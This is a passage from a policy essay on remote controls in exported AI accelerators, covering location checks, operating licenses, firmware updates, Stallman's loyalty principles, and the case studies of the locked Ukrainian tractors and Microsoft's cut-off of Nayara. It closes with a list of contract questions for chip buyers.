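A buyer of exported accelerators accepts American export terms as part of the purchase, whereas the people whom MSN turned away for using the wrong browser had never agreed to use another one. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that even a company outside the United States breaks the rules if it goes ahead with a transaction that it knows violates them. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns data-center developers to expect meaningful controls despite recent loosening. A company that has promised to keep its chips in Johor has little ground for complaint when the seller wants to check that they are there.

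But that reply covers only the terms the buyer knew about when it paid. Nvidia offered Fleet Intelligence as an option in December 2025 and announced within a year that foreign neoclouds would have to use it. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement gave no start date, no list of covered chips and no consequences for a company that declined. A neocloud that bought chips in 2025 can't tell from the announcement whether the rule covers those chips. Legislation could also change the terms after a purchase. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2025, provided for yearly reviews, over three years, of whether to add or replace requirements.

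Accelerator buyers are institutions with lawyers, and the Free Software Foundation assumed in 2007 that such buyers could look after themselves. Size alone did not help the Air Force laboratory that built the Condor cluster from PlayStations, but cloud customers have done better. In October 2026 Microsoft offered them more control over encryption keys and the ability to run disconnected from its network, which *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) connects to growing concern about who controls data. Those customers could move to another cloud company, whereas buyers of the most powerful accelerators have few other suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, Nvidia has cut its list of approved buyers in the region, and an executive at a Chinese technology company told the *Financial Times*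 that domestic suppliers had sold out.

A vendor can't waive a legal requirement, however much the customer spends, so a large buyer probably can't negotiate away the check. It can reasonably hope to negotiate notice periods, limits on the use of its data and a route of appeal.

PC owners in the old debate mostly used their own machines. Suppose instead that a Malaysian company owns a rack of accelerators, keeps it in a hall that a second company operates, and rents it to a developer in Jakarta. The operator's staff can press a key on the machine, the owner has the credentials, and the developer has the model and the data. Schoen's override requires both physical presence and the owner's credentials, so the owner and the operator could use it together to deceive the developer. If a license lapses, the developer's work stops even if the developer has broken no rule. The developer can also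 break rules without the owner's knowledge.

Governments have started to make owners responsible for who uses their chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, arguing that computing services from data centers in third countries could otherwise bypass its restrictions. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia applies the rule worldwide and still inspects customers' sites after delivery. To comply, an owner has to find out who its tenants are, and no function in the chip will do that for it.

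The most important difference is that misuse of accelerators can harm people who are party to none of these contracts. Schoen defended an owner's privacy in cases where the outsider, usually a software company, lost little by not knowing, whereas governments worry about another country's army or a dangerous model. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states without a means of verification may be unable to reach good agreements, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does badly because it cannot count on the other. This is the drawback of Schelling's secret ballot on a larger scale, since a state that cannot prove its restraint will have trouble persuading other states to show restraint in return.

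That is a strong reason to refuse an override on these chips, but it justifies only the functions that supply proof. Stopping a chip remotely proves nothing, so it needs a separate justification.

Supporters also say that the buyer gains. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues, much as CNAS does, that checks on the chips would let Commerce approve more sales. This is plausible, and a buyer refused a license today might gladly accept a location check to get one. However, the buyer would be subject to the check from the day of delivery, without any guarantee that the government would approve its next order.

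### Stallman's test of a loyal computer

Stallman's *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?* tentatively lists principles for a computer that obeys its user's decisions. The list is useful to a buyer because each principle covers one thing that a governing party might want to take away.

Even without government involvement, the H100 violates Stallman's principle of installability, because Nvidia can replace its firmware and buyers cannot. The principle requires that users be able to replace any software that somebody else can replace, and that the seller disclose any secret needed to do so. An owner veto would not fix this. Code in permanent memory would satisfy the principle because nobody can replace it, and the Free Software Foundation made the same exception in GPLv3.

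An operating license violates the principle that a computer should run whatever its user installs. Stallman accepts signature checks only if they are "fully under the user's control", and a license check that the user controls is useless to a regulator. RAND's "fixed set" design violates the principle that a computer should communicate with any machine its user chooses. Workload reports violate the principle that a computer must not help outsiders find out which code it is running. They do so even though the owner may keep them private, because Stallman concludes that a loyal computer rejects remote attestation altogether.

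A location check comes closest to meeting Stallman's conditions. If the function sat in permanent memory, signed only a random number, and let the owner switch it off, it would neither restrict the owner's software nor reveal it. The reply might still count as "disloyal communication", which Stallman also forbids, and that probably depends on whether the owner can refuse without penalty. Fleet Intelligence clearly fails because its signed reports include measurements of the firmware.

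A chip that enforces a license or reports on workloads has to be disloyal in Stallman's sense to do its job. That does not settle whether anyone should build such a chip. Stallman's principles concern whom a computer obeys, not what its user does with it, so an accelerator that fully met them would work as well for a smuggler as for a hospital.

### Five compromises

With an owner veto like the one Caliptra supports, the buyer could accept a chip that reports its location and be sure that no update would turn location reporting into a licensing requirement unless the buyer agreed. But a smuggler could use the same veto to keep flawed firmware, which is an argument for the compulsory updates that CNAS proposed.

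This objection is more serious for some functions than for others. If a flaw lets a chip run without a license, a smuggler who refuses the repair can keep using the chip for as long as it lasts, which would be a serious loss to the licensor. With a location check, old firmware helps the smuggler mainly if the flaw exposes the identity key. The repair may then come too late, because a copied key can sign any reply, including one that gives a new version number. The governing party would have to stop accepting that key and send an inspector.

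For buyers who mean to comply, the vendor can make refusal of a firmware update visible and temporary. Each chip's signed reply would state its firmware version, and the buyer would have, say, 60 days to examine an update. After that, the governing party would treat a chip with old firmware as one that had not replied. If owners had updated 9,700 of 10,000 chips by then, inspectors would have 300 to ask about. The vendor should also issue repairs to the governing function separately from new features, so that buyers can accept either without the other.

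Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, consider similar mechanisms for rules that several governments would sign. They would limit the lifetimes of updates to keep everyone current, and extend those lifetimes when the parties disagree. A baseline set of rules would serve as the fallback and as a kind of "Bill of Rights". The fallback is the valuable part for a buyer, because a disagreement between the governments would return its chips to known terms and would not by itself shut them down.

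The governing party's key could also be limited to one disclosed function, such as signing replies to location checks. The limit has to be in the circuitry or in permanent memory, because the next update can remove a limit written in replaceable firmware unless the buyer can veto it. Losing such a key is also less dangerous than losing a license-signing key, since a thief who extracts it can fake the location of only one chip. A buyer who must accept some control should ask for this kind, because it lets the governing party detect diversion and burdens an honest buyer very little.

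Inspectable code is not enough by itself to protect a buyer. Aarne and Petrie observe that buyers are usually poorly placed to judge a chip's security and that vendors rush products out to stay ahead of competitors. They prefer open designs under expert review and name OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising examples. But they also warn that reviewers may miss a deliberate weakness, citing speculation that the National Security Agency intentionally weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Publishing source code also does not show that a given chip runs it, so the buyer needs to be able to build the firmware from source and compare its hash with the one the chip reports.

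For blocs of countries that distrust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors, one from each bloc, in a device that could lock down whenever their outputs differ. They estimate that this would perhaps raise the cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. The design protects the buyer well against secret access, because each processor would block a hidden function in the other. But it also makes deliberate interruption easier, because either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor disagree.

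The governing function can instead go into a separate device outside the chip. Harack and colleagues propose putting narrow-purpose verification hardware into data centers and building another data center, checked by both sides, to run computations on confidential material. They think such a scheme could verify compliance with rules about data-center computing within a few years, given serious effort. An accelerator would contain no additional foreign key, and its owner could see and unplug the extra device and sell the chip without it. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, as quoted by Rehman, suggests that American law might accept such a device, since it includes a definition that covers physical mechanisms along with software, firmware and hardware.

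A smuggler would leave the device behind. A monitor in the data center might detect that chips had disappeared, but it could not locate them or stop anyone from using them. It is therefore nearly useless against owners who want to hide their chips, though it suits those who want to prove what they do at a known site.

The last compromise is an agreed way for the controls to end. Device Ownership Transfer lets an owner erase its own keys when it sells a chip, but proposals for governed chips seldom explain how a governing party would give up control. Government rules can be short-lived. The American executive order that required reports on very large training runs lasted about fifteen months. If a government repealed a licensing rule 30 days into a chip's 90-day license and closed the office that signed the licenses, the chip would still stop 60 days later because no office would remain to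 renew its license.

To prevent this, the licensor could sign a release for each chip that permanently turns off the check, perhaps by burning a fuse, and deposit it with a neutral party when the chip is sold. Each release would work on only one chip, which limits the harm if a release is stolen. Resale needs a different arrangement, because the rule may still apply to the new owner. The seller needs a written discharge from its duties and a record that the chip's identity now belongs to the new owner. Otherwise, the seller may have to explain years later why a chip it no longer owns has stopped responding.

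### Tractors in Chechnya and e-mail in India

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister report in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that satellite positioning showed some of them traveling more than 700 miles to a village in Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely. The account comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol, and later reports, such as the German broadcaster DW's, repeat it.

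Few people would object to that use of a remote lock, but the activist Cory Doctorow saw it as a warning. The subtitle of his Pluralistic essay *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* reads, "What John Deere did to Russian looters, anyone can do to farmers, anywhere." Whether he was right depends partly on who sent the command. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, reports that the dealership did, while the Prindle Institute (2022), which writes about ethics, attributes it to John Deere. If the dealer locked its own stock, the lock served the owner, like the feature that lets people disable a stolen phone. If the manufacturer can do the same after a sale, the lock works equally well against farmers, who then depend on the manufacturer not to misuse it.

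The lock did not fully protect the machines. The contact had heard that the thieves found consultants in Russia to help them get around it, and noted that they could also sell the machines for parts. Smugglers of accelerators would have the same two options, with far more money at stake.

Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian company that runs a refinery processing 400,000 barrels a day, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company on July 18, 2025. The EU did so because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara. Nayara told a court in Delhi that its employees could not reach their official e-mail or company data, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The company said that it held "fully paid-up licences" (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm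 in Delhi High Court* (2025)). It also complained that Microsoft had acted solely on its own reading of the sanctions, S&P Global reported.

Nayara moved its staff to an Indian e-mail provider and went to court under India's arbitration law. The court issued a notice on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing, WorldECR (2025) reports. The court left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. The customer was in India, the vendor was American and the rule was European, so Nayara lost its e-mail over a law that its own country had not passed. A European official might fairly answer that the sanctions were meant to make business difficult for a company partly owned by Rosneft.

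Microsoft needed no special hardware to cut off Nayara's service, since it controlled the accounts. An operating license in a chip would have left Nayara worse off. Microsoft had to act to cut off the service, and a court could press it to reverse that action. A license lapses when the licensor does nothing, so the buyer would need an order compelling someone to sign a new one, and a court in Delhi can put more pressure on a company with business in India than on a licensing office in Washington. Nayara's service was restored twelve days after the sanctions, so if it had owned accelerators with ten days left on their licenses when the sanctions were imposed, they would have stopped before the dispute ended. Replacing a cluster is also much harder than changing e-mail providers.

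### Questions for the contract

No vendor can promise to disobey its own government. It can disclose what it has built, and agree to notice periods, refunds and a forum for disputes. A buyer should have written answers to these questions before it pays:

1. Which functions allow anyone outside the buyer's company to learn about the chip, limit it or stop it, and will the vendor warrant that there are no others?
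2. Who holds the key to each function, in which country, and which governments can order its use?
3. Can an update add a function without the buyer's signature? If the chip supports two signatures, will the vendor store the buyer's key in it, and does the vendor keep a key that overrides the buyer's?
4. How long may the buyer examine new firmware before refusal has consequences, and do security repairs come separately from other changes?
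5. If the chip cannot reach a server, or a renewal is late, does it continue, slow down or stop, and after how many days?
6. Do new requirements apply to chips that the buyer already owns? If so, which models, from what date, and what happens to a buyer who declines?
7. Who receives the location and workload reports, may they pass them on, and does the buyer get a copy? Nvidia's announcement did not say whether data from Fleet Intelligence would reach the Commerce Department outside audits, according to Voltgrid News.
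8. What must tenants accept, and who answers for a tenant who breaks the rules without the owner's knowledge?
9. Can the buyer check the chip's attestations without the vendor's servers, and build the firmware from source to compare the hashes?
10. Before cutting off service, must the vendor give notice and cite the rule it relies on? Which court or arbitrator can order it to restore service, and how quickly?
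11. Who signs the release when the buyer sells the chip or the rule lapses, and what does the buyer receive if nobody does?
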